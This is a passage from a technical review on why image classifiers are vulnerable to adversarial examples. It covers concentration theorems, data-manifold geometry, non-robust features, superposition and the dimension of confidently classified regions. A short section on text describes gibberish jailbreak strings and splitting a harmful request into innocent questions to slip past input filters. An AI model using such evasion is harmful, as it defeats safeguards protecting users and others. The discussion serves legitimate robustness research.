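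Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues prove that one does exist if each class also has little probability within 2ε of the sets that the other classes occupy. The classifier gives each class's label to everything within ε of that class's set. The proof does not provide a way to learn those sets from examples.

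They illustrate this with two classes on a high-dimensional sphere. Points in the first class lie at distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 from a fixed point P. The second class is uniform over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary between them is robust, because a step of 0.01 takes only a tenth of the first class across it, and nearly all of the second class is far away, near the equator if P is the pole. The density of the first class has no upper limit near P, so Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for the sphere, which resembles their cube theorem, gives no useful bound here.

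### How far real images fit the theorems

Researchers have tried to measure how much of the observed vulnerability the theorems can explain. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues looked for an error region that contains 1% of the digits but is as far as possible from the rest. They used a half-space along the direction in which the digits vary most, and its average distance from the digits was 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so its error rate did not force its errors to be that close. A second half-space, along a direction in which the digits hardly vary, contained only 0.01% of the digits, but its average distance from them was 0.084.

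Fawzi and colleagues compared their generator bound with real networks on CIFAR-10, using a generator with 100 latent numbers. The bound implies that at least a quarter of images can be made to change label by a change of at most 10% of the image's norm. For ordinarily trained networks, a change of only about 0.02% was enough for a quarter of the images, and for an adversarially trained network, 0.2% was enough. These changes are 50 to 500 times smaller than the bound. When the altered image also had to be one that the generator could produce, the required change was 0.5% to 0.8%. Part of the difference may come from the bound itself, which the researchers consider loose because their estimate of the generator's smoothness is conservative.

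The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes studies that estimate the concentration of image data sets to find the best robustness any classifier could achieve on them. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* notes that such studies have used small images, mainly from MNIST and CIFAR-10. These studies do not show how concentration or vulnerability changes when the same scene has more pixels.

Shafahi and colleagues addressed that question by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They proved that if the blocks are b pixels wide, the best achievable robustness, measured as a distance, grows by a factor of b. The norm of the image grows by the same factor, so extra pixels alone do not make robust classification harder. But ordinarily trained classifiers became much easier to fool as the digits grew. For adversarially trained classifiers, the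 tolerated distance doubled when the digits went from 28 to 56 pixels across and doubled again from 56 to 112, as the theory predicts.

They also compared classifiers for two ten-class data sets of nearly the same dimension, enlarged MNIST digits (3,136 values per image) and CIFAR-10 (3,072). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The paper attributes this to CIFAR-10's weaker correlations between neighbouring pixels and its more varied, more spread-out classes.

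### The same pictures at several resolutions

Block-enlarged digits contain no new detail, unlike real high-resolution photographs. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* therefore starts from large pictures and shrinks them. It uses three collections:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of dishes in 30 classes.
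- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated pictures, and the task is to tell which of ten generators made each one.

The researchers first measured how localised the classes are. They enclosed all the images of a class in a box aligned with the directions in which those images vary, and computed λ = −ln(volume)/n, where n is the dimension of the space. A larger λ means the box fills a smaller part of the space, after adjusting for dimension. As the resolution increased from 32 × 32 to 96 × 96 pixels, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB. The average VegSeed box had a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ at the lowest resolution and about 10⁻³⁴⁹⁰⁰ at the highest.

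These volumes are rough estimates. Fitting the box requires more images than dimensions, and an image of 96 × 96 pixels has 27,648 values, so the researchers created at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering the originals. VegSeed has only 300 originals per class, and a box around their variants may miss much of the true variety. Much of the localisation is also a property of the whole collection rather than the separate classes. At 96 × 96 pixels, λ was already 2.31 for all the VegSeed images together. The classes became smaller relative to the whole collection as resolution rose, but the study did not measure whether they were well separated, which robustness also requires.

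Even so, the estimates are far outside the range where the cube theorem is informative. With λ at 0.80, the theorem guarantees adversarial examples only when the mean squared change per pixel value reaches about 0.25, the equivalent of changing every value by half the brightness range. Real attacks need mean squared changes of only about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶.

The researchers then trained 192 networks, using four architectures at four resolutions on three image collections. They trained each architecture with no defence and with each of three defences, which were adversarial training, JPEG compression and noise removal. For each correctly classified image, they used a gradient attack to search for the smallest change that made the network misclassify it. The table gives the mean squared change that was enough to cause errors on 90% of these images for the most robust of the 16 networks at each resolution.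 The last two columns convert this figure into a straight-line distance.

| Collection | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | Distance, 64 × 64 | Distance, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The change per pixel value fell by a factor of about 6 for Food-30, 15 for VegSeed and more than 20 for ResynthDB. By this measure the attacks became easier, and the paper reports the same trend at other success rates. But the total distance rose because the larger images have 39 times as many values.

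The figures for all three collections fall between two simple cases. If the distance to an error stayed fixed while the cube gained dimensions, as in the cube theorem with a constant U, the mean squared change would fall by a factor of 39. If robustness grew in step with the image, as with the best possible classifiers for enlarged digits, the mean squared change would stay the same and the distance would grow by a factor of 6.25. In the three collections, errors moved further away as resolution rose, but more slowly than the images grew.

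Unlike the attacks so far, which could produce any wrong label, a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, whose region may be a small part of the cube. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* extends the cube theorem to this case. If every label's region fills at least a share V₀ of the cube, the attacker needs an extra distance of about √(ln(1/V₀)/π). For V₀ of 1%, this is 1.2 in any dimension. For a fixed mean squared change, the total distance grows with the square root of the dimension, so the extra distance becomes a negligible fraction of the total in high dimensions. Like the cube theorem, this result assumes a limit on density that the localisation estimates contradict. Its condition on V₀ may also fail, because a classifier can be accurate on real images and still assign almost all the static in the rest of the cube to one label.

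In the experiments, targeted attacks on the 64 × 64 images needed 3.5 to 3.8 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones, averaged over target labels. At 400 × 400, the ratio fell to 2.3 for VegSeed and 2.6 for Food-30. For ResynthDB it fell at first but ended at 3.9, above its starting value. The researchers suggest that the changes there are so small that numerical fluctuations affect the ratio. The absolute gap between targeted and untargeted attacks shrank in all three collections, but this is weaker evidence because both needed smaller changes per pixel value at higher resolution.

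### What geometry leaves unexplained

The theorems about whole data distributions do not explain why attacks on real images become easier as resolution increases, because those images do not meet the theorems' assumptions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* leaves open whether the cause is the design of the networks or high-dimensional geometry combined with the structure of the data. The results on enlarged digits suggest that training is at least part of the cause, since ordinary training produced more fragile classifiers at higher resolution even though the task had not become fundamentally harder.

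The result for Gaussian noise applies to real networks, but it starts from their error rate in noise and does not explain why that rate is so high. Training on noisy images does not remove the errors. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, a CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of standard deviation 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

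The origin of the errors is easier to see in the concentric-spheres task. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network that computes a weighted sum of an input's 500 squared coordinates, along axes chosen during training, and compares the sum with 1. It classifies every point correctly only if every weight lies between 0.59 and 1. A random point has some of its length along all 500 axes, so errors in individual weights mostly cancel out and only the average weight matters, but for a point close to a single axis, the sum depends mainly on one weight. After training on a million points, at least 325 of the weights were outside the correct range, yet the estimated error rate was 10⁻¹¹ or lower.

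With 50 million training points, the same network learned a perfect boundary. But when the researchers started from a perfect boundary and trained on the smaller set, errors appeared within 1,000 steps. The average loss fell while the worst-case loss rose sharply, because training made the network more confident on typical points and was barely affected by rare ones. The researchers suggest that image classifiers may likewise combine many slightly wrong correlations into answers that are usually right, but they did not test this on real images.

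## Do adversarial examples lie outside the region that real data occupy?

Training adjusts a network only at the inputs it receives, and real images fill a tiny part of the input space. According to the off-manifold account, most adversarial examples lie just outside that part. On this account, real data are low-dimensional and training does not constrain the network in the remaining directions, so the decision boundary can pass very close to the data in those directions.

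### From low-dimensional data to nearby errors

Real data lie on or near a low-dimensional part of input space called the data manifold. Its codimension is the dimension of the input space minus the dimension of the manifold. A sheet of paper in a room has two dimensions and a codimension of one, because only one direction is perpendicular to the sheet. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) report in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that 216 directions contain 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10 images. If those directions contained all of the variance, the images would not vary along the other 2,856.

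Melamed and colleagues also prove that training can leave a network's weights unchanged in unused directions. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLUs, only that layer is trained, and the training data lie exactly in a flat subspace. Each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to a unit's weights. These inputs have no component perpendicular to the subspace, so the perpendicular part of the weights keeps its random initial values. The output therefore still responds to changes that never occur in the data. With high probability, its slope in the perpendicular directions is at least √(au/2), where a is the fraction of units that are on and u is the fraction of directions that are unused. If half the units are on and 93% of directions are unused, as in the CIFAR-10 estimate, the slope is at least 0.48.

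A steep slope does not guarantee that the label changes, but a separate theorem shows that a comparatively short perpendicular step does change it. The theorem requires far more unused directions than hidden units, and with 2,856 unused directions it applies only to networks with at most eight hidden units. The direction of the step depends only on the label the network gives, so the same pattern works on many inputs. Starting training from smaller random weights reduces the problem, as does L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights and so shrinks those that the data do not support.

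A linear classifier shows how small weights add up. Suppose the data vary in only one direction, x, and are always zero in 3,000 others. The classifier computes the score

s = x + 0.1 (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₃₀₀₀)

and chooses a label by the sign of s. The 3,000 extra weights make no difference on real data. For a data point at x = 1, the boundary is 1 away along the data direction. But the shortest distance to a flat boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, which here is 1/√(1 + 3,000 × 0.1²) = 1/√31, or about 0.18. The shortest step changes x by only 0.03 and each of the other values by 0.003.

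Random noise rarely reaches an error this close, as with the flat boundary in the first section. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports the same result for networks that distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes. For the median pair of classes, a gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. The researchers then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these images, up to twice as long as the successful attack, and fooled the network on only 0.17% of these images. With changes up to ten times as long, they fooled it on 41%.

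### What brings the boundary close to the data

Versions of the off-manifold account differ over what determines the position of the decision boundary. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, attribute it to overfitting. They first show that high dimension alone is not enough to produce adversarial examples. In their example, the left half of each 100 × 100 image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half. Crossing its boundary meant turning the right half grey, which a person would also see as halfway between the classes.

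The researchers then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. With regularisation, the boundary stayed within 3° of the one midway between the class averages. Without regularisation, the classifier used directions that happened to separate the noise images. Its boundary turned by 87°, so barely visible changes to an image were enough to cross it.

Such tilting barely reduces accuracy if the data hardly vary in the new direction. Tanay and Griffin consider Gaussian data with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the low-variance direction changes only 0.2% of the labels, but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point. In linear classifiers trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, weaker regularisation tilted the boundary more, and test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation. Regularisation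 stopped helping when they rescaled the images so that every direction had equal variance. The classifier then had a test error of only 1.5%, but changes of about 10⁻¹⁸ moved images across its boundary. Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks overfit in a similar way, but did not test this.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, emphasise missing training data instead. A classifier that resists every change of size ε must be right throughout a tube containing all points within ε of the manifold. The tube has the full dimension of the input space, even if the manifold is only a curve or a surface. Adversarial training directly constrains the network only in small balls around the training points. For a surface of area S in d dimensions, the paper's bound implies that balls of radius ε around N points fill at most

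2πNε²/(dS)

of the tube. One of its test problems has two parallel squares with a total area of 800 and 450 training points, which are enough to put every point of the squares within a distance of 1 of a training point. In 500 dimensions, balls of radius 1 around those points would fill less than 1% of the tube.

The experiments support this concern. In another test problem, the two classes are concentric circles in a plane, with 1,000 training points on each. Adding dimensions in which the data never vary made ordinarily trained networks steadily easier to attack, although the task had not changed. On the squares, adversarial training also became less effective as the codimension rose. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, remained robust. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019),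 therefore replaced the balls with larger regions, each containing the points closer to one training image than to any other. It reports improved robustness on MNIST and competitive results on CIFAR-10.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) argue in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that training pulls the boundary towards the data. In their model, the boundary first moves close to the whole image manifold and then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. If the network's scores change steeply in the directions perpendicular to the manifold, a shallow dimple is enough for a confident answer, but the same steepness leaves each image a short step from an error. When the researchers trained a ResNet50 network on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the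 data and then fluctuated without falling further, as the model predicts. On this view, adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples.

### How much the angles prove

Both groups also measured the angle between attacks and the manifold. In high codimension, an angle near 90° is weak evidence, because nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to the manifold. The table shows how many attacks on the concentric circles were within 10° of perpendicular, and how many random directions would be.

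| Codimension | Attacks within 10° | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At a codimension of 500, the attacks were less perpendicular than random directions would be. At a codimension of 1, they were much more perpendicular than random directions, but the only perpendicular direction in that case leads straight towards or away from the other circle. The fall in robustness as the codimension rises is therefore better evidence for the account than the angles are.

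For real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. Changing those numbers slightly shows which directions stay on the approximate manifold. They measured how much of an attack lay in these directions and how much that part contributed to the change in the network's scores. They also ran attacks restricted to these directions. The table shows the on-manifold share of an attack's squared length, calculated from the average length ratio they report.

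| Data set | Manifold dimensions | Share of a random direction on the manifold | Share of an attack on the manifold | Share of the attack's effect | Distance needed by on-manifold attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 2% | 7% | 8% | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4% | 3% | 4% | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 2% | 3% | 2% | 5.7 times |

The last three columns are not independent evidence. If the scores are roughly linear over the length of an attack, the share of the effect equals the share of the squared length, and the extra distance is one divided by the square root of that share. The measurements fit both relations closely.

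The attacks also moved images along the manifold about as much as a random direction would, and more on MNIST. This is consistent with the premise that training does not suppress sensitivity in unused directions, but it gives little support to the dimpled manifold model's stronger claim that networks become especially sensitive in them. The approximation of the manifold was also coarse. By the paper's figures, the average CIFAR-10 image was 7.88 from its reconstruction, while a typical attack moved it by only about 0.3. The method can therefore show which directions an attack uses, but not whether the altered image is further from the true manifold than the original.

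### Errors among realistic images

Some errors lie on the manifold. In the concentric-spheres task, Gilmer and colleagues used a gradient search that kept every point on its own sphere, and it still found errors. Stutz, Hein and Schiele looked for similar errors in image data in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), using generative models to approximate the manifold where it was not known exactly. They confirmed that ordinary attacks produce examples off the manifold, but also found adversarial examples on it.

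On-manifold adversarial examples behave like ordinary test errors. Stutz and colleagues found that networks that resist them better also generalise better, and that training on them improves accuracy on new images. Resistance to ordinary attacks is partly separate. For a fixed network design, better generalisation, for example from more training data, did not reduce this resistance. More realistic training images can therefore remove on-manifold errors without necessarily removing the errors that ordinary attacks cause.

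On-manifold errors also tend to be further from the original input. In Fawzi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, attacks restricted to images that the generator could produce needed larger changes than unrestricted attacks. On-manifold changes are often meaningful to people. In Shamir and colleagues' examples, an attack that changes the network's answer from "plane" to "ship" colors the grass around the plane blue, and one that changes it from 8 to 2 starts to open the loops of the 8. If such a change goes far enough, the correct label changes as well, and the network's new answer is no longer an error.

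Some defences try to remove the off-manifold part of an input by projecting the input onto an approximation of the data manifold before classification. Even a perfect projection would not fix errors on inputs that already lie on the manifold.

### Predictive patterns that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues offer a rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argue that images contain non-robust features, patterns that help to predict the correct label but that a tiny change can reverse. On this view, an attack exploits a pattern that helps the network classify ordinary images.

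Many weak signals can form such a feature. Suppose each of 3,000 pixel values averages 0.01 above mid-grey in one class and 0.01 below it in the other, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single value barely helps to tell the classes apart, but the sum of all 3,000 separates them almost perfectly, because each class average is about 5.5 standard deviations from the midpoint. Shifting every value by 0.02, a fifth of its standard deviation, moves an average member of one class to the average of the other.

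The main evidence is an experiment that Shamir and colleagues describe in a simplified form, with pictures of cats and guacamole:

1. Train a network to tell the two classes apart.
2. Alter each training image slightly so that this network gives it the other label.
3. Train a new network on the altered images alone, with the labels that look wrong to a person.
4. Test the new network on ordinary images.

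The new network was trained only on cats labelled "guacamole" and guacamole labelled "cat", but it classifies many ordinary images correctly. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this happens because the alterations contain real features of the other class, which the new network learns.

Shamir and colleagues explain the result geometrically. Suppose the first network's boundary passes at a distance ε from each image, and the attack moves each image 2ε, to the other side. The second network must put each altered image on the side of its own boundary that matches the new label. If that boundary also passes at a distance ε from its training images, it ends up close to the first network's boundary, with the original images on their correct sides. This explanation does not require the alterations to predict anything about real images. The experiment alone does not show which explanation is correct.

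The accounts conflict less if real data lie near the manifold rather than exactly on it. Non-robust features help classify real images, so they cannot be strictly off-manifold, in directions along which those images never vary. But the 2,856 CIFAR-10 directions outside the leading 216 contain 5% of the variance, and a classifier may find useful signals there. Shamir and his co-authors regard the two accounts as complementary and associate non-robust features with off-manifold directions.

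### Interference between features inside the network

Two papers from 2025 investigate whether adversarial examples arise from the way networks store information. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions by assigning them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Because the directions overlap, activating one feature slightly changes the reading of others, an effect called interference. An ordinary image activates few features, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can make it add up by activating many features at once. For example, if 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, activating all of them at a strength of 0.1 raises the target's reading by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

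Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with an artificial task in which they could recompute the correct label after any change. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Networks with fewer dimensions than classes were vulnerable, and packing more classes into the same number of dimensions lowered their accuracy under attack.

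Interference may also explain why one attack can fool several networks. When the training data did not constrain how networks arranged their features, attacks on one network fooled another, trained from a different random start, only 5% of the time. When correlations in the data forced both networks into nearly the same arrangement, the attacks fooled the second network 98% of the time. The attacks also pointed close to the direction the theory predicts (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). This match is weaker evidence, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and the attack follows gradients by design.

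Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the output of image classifiers and used its geometry to predict how an attack on one class would affect the scores of uninvolved classes. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so interference in this layer cannot be the only cause of vulnerability. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

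Their results also suggest a drawback to regularisation. In networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay, a form of L2 regularisation, compressed the internal representation from 29 effective dimensions to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Regularisation may therefore increase interference inside a network while reducing the leftover input weights that Melamed and her co-authors describe.

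In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that more superposition generally made small networks more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition directly in ResNet18, a larger image classifier, so they counted active features using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a layer's activity into individual features. In the last stage, a multi-step gradient attack raised the average count from 126 to 351, as expected from interference, but a single-step attack barely changed it.

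This mechanism connects the off-manifold account with the non-robust features account. Stevinson et al. expect these attacks to lie off the manifold because they activate features in combinations that natural data do not produce. The individual features can still be useful, and Gorton and Lewis suggest that this is why a network trained on altered, mislabelled images can classify ordinary ones.

### Unusual and ordinary text

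Text has no exact counterpart to a small perpendicular step, so for prompts "off-manifold" can only mean that a string is unlike anything people write. The gibberish strings that some attacks use plausibly fit this description. Interference may explain why they work, since language models also store many features in few dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B has to choose among more than 128,000 tokens using a 4,096-dimensional internal representation. However, their experiments used artificial data and images, not prompts.

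Fluent harmful requests, by contrast, lie within the region that real text occupies, because people write them. If a model complies with one, that request belongs to the unsafe set. OpenAI's simulations of ChatGPT traffic showed that even ordinary conversations contain some unsafe inputs.

A filter that rejects unusual strings might therefore stop gibberish attacks, but it would miss harmful requests in everyday wording. Making it stricter would not fix this, and would block more harmless but unusual messages, such as computer code or text in a rare language. An attacker who splits a harmful request into innocent questions, as Rando and colleagues describe, gives such a filter even less to detect.

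## How many inputs does a network confidently assign to one class?

A classifier labels every possible input, including the coloured static that makes up almost all of the input space, and it can be as confident about static as about photographs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, estimated how many possible images lead to each output of a small network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. The network classified 97.8% of test digits correctly, but it also assigned the great majority of all possible images to one of the two digits, with more confidence than it had for any real digit. The researchers looked at hundreds of images sampled from across the range of outputs, and none was recognisable.

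Counting inputs this way is slow, and the method had not converged for an 18-layer network. Two studies of larger networks instead measured the dimension of confident regions, which is easier to estimate than their volume.

### Searching random slices

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, study the set of inputs to which a network gives a class a probability above some threshold, usually 50%. They estimate its dimension in three steps:

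1. Choose a training image from another class and a random flat slice of d dimensions that passes through it.
2. Starting from that image and staying within the slice, use gradient search to raise the probability of the target class as far as possible.
3. Repeat this with other images and slices, and with larger values of d, to find the smallest d at which the search typically reaches 50%.

This smallest d estimates the codimension of the region. Two random lines in a room almost never meet, because their dimensions add up to only 2, but a line and a plane, whose dimensions add up to 3, almost always do. In general, two randomly placed flat sets meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, the dimension of the whole space. So if d is the smallest dimension at which slices hit the region, the region behaves like a flat set of dimension D − d.

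A confident region is not flat or infinite, but Gordon's escape theorem extends the argument to sets of other shapes. It replaces the dimension with the square of the Gaussian width. To find this width, project the region onto a sphere of radius 1 around the starting image, which keeps only the directions in which the region is visible from there. If S is the projection and g is a list of D independent standard normal numbers, the width is

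w(S) = E [ max g · x over all x in S ].

A random slice will probably miss the region if w² is well below D − d. For a flat set of dimension n, w² is about n, so the two definitions agree.

For a network with over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the region of inputs confidently assigned to each of the ten classes had an effective dimension above 3,000, out of a possible 3,072. Searching a random slice of fewer than 72 dimensions that passed through a picture of something else was enough to find an image the network classified as the target class. By the same definition, photographs of a single class have an effective dimension of only about 4.5.

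### Climbing from noise

Salvatore and colleagues define the perceptual manifold of a class as the set of all images in the cube to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample from it, they start with a uniformly random image and use gradient search to raise the log-probability of the class until the probability passes 0.9, resetting any pixel value that leaves the range from 0 to 1. They compute two kinds of dimension from up to a million of these samples.

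The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over different directions. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal directions, it equals

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Ten directions with equal variance give a ratio of 10. If one of the ten has 100 times the variance of each of the others, the ratio drops to 1.2.

The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates a set's dimension by comparing each sample's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours. In a d-dimensional set, the volume within a distance r grows as rᵈ, so in high dimensions the second neighbour is barely further away than the first. The median ratio of the two distances is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.035 in twenty. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with d, so the method gives only a lower bound for perceptual manifolds.

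These measures were applied to a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. For CLIP, the perceptual manifold contains the images whose score for a given caption is at least 0.6.

| Network | Input dimensions | Participation ratio, network | Participation ratio, photographs | Nearest-neighbour dimension, network | Nearest-neighbour dimension, photographs |
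|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images of cats | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, full-size scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |

CLIP's results were practically the same for a caption of random letters, which no photograph matches, as for "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples looked like noise in both cases. The threshold of 0.6 is also very strict. Noise scores about 0.25, and photographs typically score only about 0.3 for a simple caption that describes them, so CLIP's perceptual manifold for "cat" leaves out typical photographs of cats.

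The figure of 10 for CIFAR-10 photographs conflicts with the participation ratio of about 260 that Fort and colleagues reported for the same classes. But they also found that 98 directions contain 90% of the variance, which means the ratio can be at most 98/0.9², or about 121. The figure of 10 is therefore more plausible than 260, and both are far below 3,060.

Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment. A grid with ten points along each of 20 directions contains 10²⁰ points, while one with 3,060 directions contains 10³⁰⁶⁰. They conclude that networks confidently assign to a concept exponentially many images that people would not.

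They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. For the most robust networks, the participation ratio averaged about 250 and the nearest-neighbour dimension about 150. A network with a robust accuracy of 43% had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class, and all its samples looked like noise. At 71% robust accuracy, some samples were recognisable as deer, dogs and horses, and these came from classes with ratios of 80, 133 and 140. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

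### From high dimension to short distance

To explain why a high-dimensional region should be close to every image, Salvatore and colleagues model it as a d-dimensional ellipsoid centred on a random point of the cube. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The squared difference between two random values from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width adds 1/6. In the other d directions, the image is about √(d/6) from the centre and has to cover only the part of this distance beyond R.

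The simulation used random radii between 6 and 30. The squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones, compared with 512 between two random images. The formula gives the right value for low dimensions, but for the full 3,072 dimensions, where R is 19.3, it gives only about 11 because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and so ignores how far a random image lies beyond the shortest radii. Solving for the nearest point on the ellipsoid gives about 52, in line with the simulation.

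In this model, the distance depends on the region's size as well as its dimension. If R were 1 instead of 19.3, a full-dimensional ellipsoid would be at a squared distance of about 468, hardly closer than a single point. The researchers chose the radii so that the ellipsoid's volume roughly matches their estimate for the standard network's perceptual manifold. But an ellipsoid with these radii has about 10²⁷⁵ times the volume of the whole cube, so no set of valid images can have that volume.

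The distances in real networks follow the predicted trend. The squared distance from the starting noise to the point where the search stopped was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional perceptual manifolds and approached zero for the highest-dimensional ones.

### Why high dimension does not mean large volume

An image can have a probability above 0.9 for only one class, so the ten CIFAR-10 classes each fill at most 10% of the cube on average, even though all of them have a participation ratio close to the maximum. Salvatore and colleagues write that a 3,060-dimensional perceptual manifold fills nearly all of image space, but this can't be true of every class. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, where the threshold was 0.8, the average share is at most 0.1%. The shares could be far smaller or very unequal. In the network that distinguishes 0s from 1s, Liu and colleagues estimated that outputs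 in the range of real digits were at least e²⁰⁰⁰ times rarer than the most common output. The exact factors are unreliable, since some of their estimates exceed the number of possible images.

In the strict topological sense, every non-empty perceptual manifold has all 3,072 dimensions, even in the most robust network. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so if the network gives one image a probability above 0.9 for a class, it does the same for all images close enough to that one, in every direction. The set of all images that a person would call a cat also has 3,072 dimensions, because a person doesn't notice a tiny change to any pixel. Networks differ instead in how the samples are spread.

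The spread of the samples does not determine the volume either. The slightly shrunken cube from the first section has the highest possible participation ratio but almost no volume. A cross made of 3,072 perpendicular lines of equal length also has a ratio of 3,072, and it has no volume. The cutting-plane method has the same limitation, because it depends only on the directions in which the region is visible from the starting image. Moving every point of a region halfway towards that image changes none of these directions, so the effective dimension measured from there stays the same, but the volume shrinks by a factor of about 10⁹²⁵.

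The samples may also have inherited their spread from the noise they started as. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive a rule for how the number of samples affects the participation ratio. If the samples include every pixel, the rule is

1/measured ratio ≈ 1/number of samples + 1/true ratio.

By this rule, a million images of uniform noise would score about 3,063 in 3,072 dimensions and about 131,000 in 150,528 dimensions. The standard networks' scores are almost the same, so their samples apparently kept nearly all the spread of the starting noise. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a similar bias in measurements inside language models, where noise that is equal in all directions raises the participation ratio towards the dimension of the whole space.

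The measurements support the claim that almost any random image is close to one that the network confidently calls a cat. A simpler argument supports the claim that networks confidently mislabel exponentially many images. Suppose a network confidently labels one noise image "cat", along with every image that differs from it by at most one grey level in each of its 3,072 values. That makes 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, mislabeled images, but they are only about one in 10⁵⁹³² of all possible images.

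Salvatore and colleagues offer evidence that the starting noise does not determine everything, since robust networks began from the same kind of noise and ended with much lower participation ratios. However, the ratio can fall a long way without the samples losing spread in any direction. For example, if uniform noise gains variance in ten directions, and the gain totals 23% of its original variance, its participation ratio drops from 3,072 to about 262. The variances in individual directions do show that the samples from robust networks are compressed in some directions, though much less than photographs are.

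The researchers also repeated the search from natural images. Across networks, the distances from these images correlated strongly with the distances from noise and were slightly shorter. This matters for robustness, which concerns natural images, but the researchers did not report the dimension of the new samples. Fort and colleagues provide better evidence on dimension. They started their searches at training images and still found more than 3,000 dimensions, and the distribution of starting points had no effect.

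Neither study measured volume directly. A simple test would count the random starting images that have a probability above 0.9 before the search begins. With a million images, this would give a usable estimate for any region that fills much more than a millionth of the cube.

### How far the regions extend between photographs

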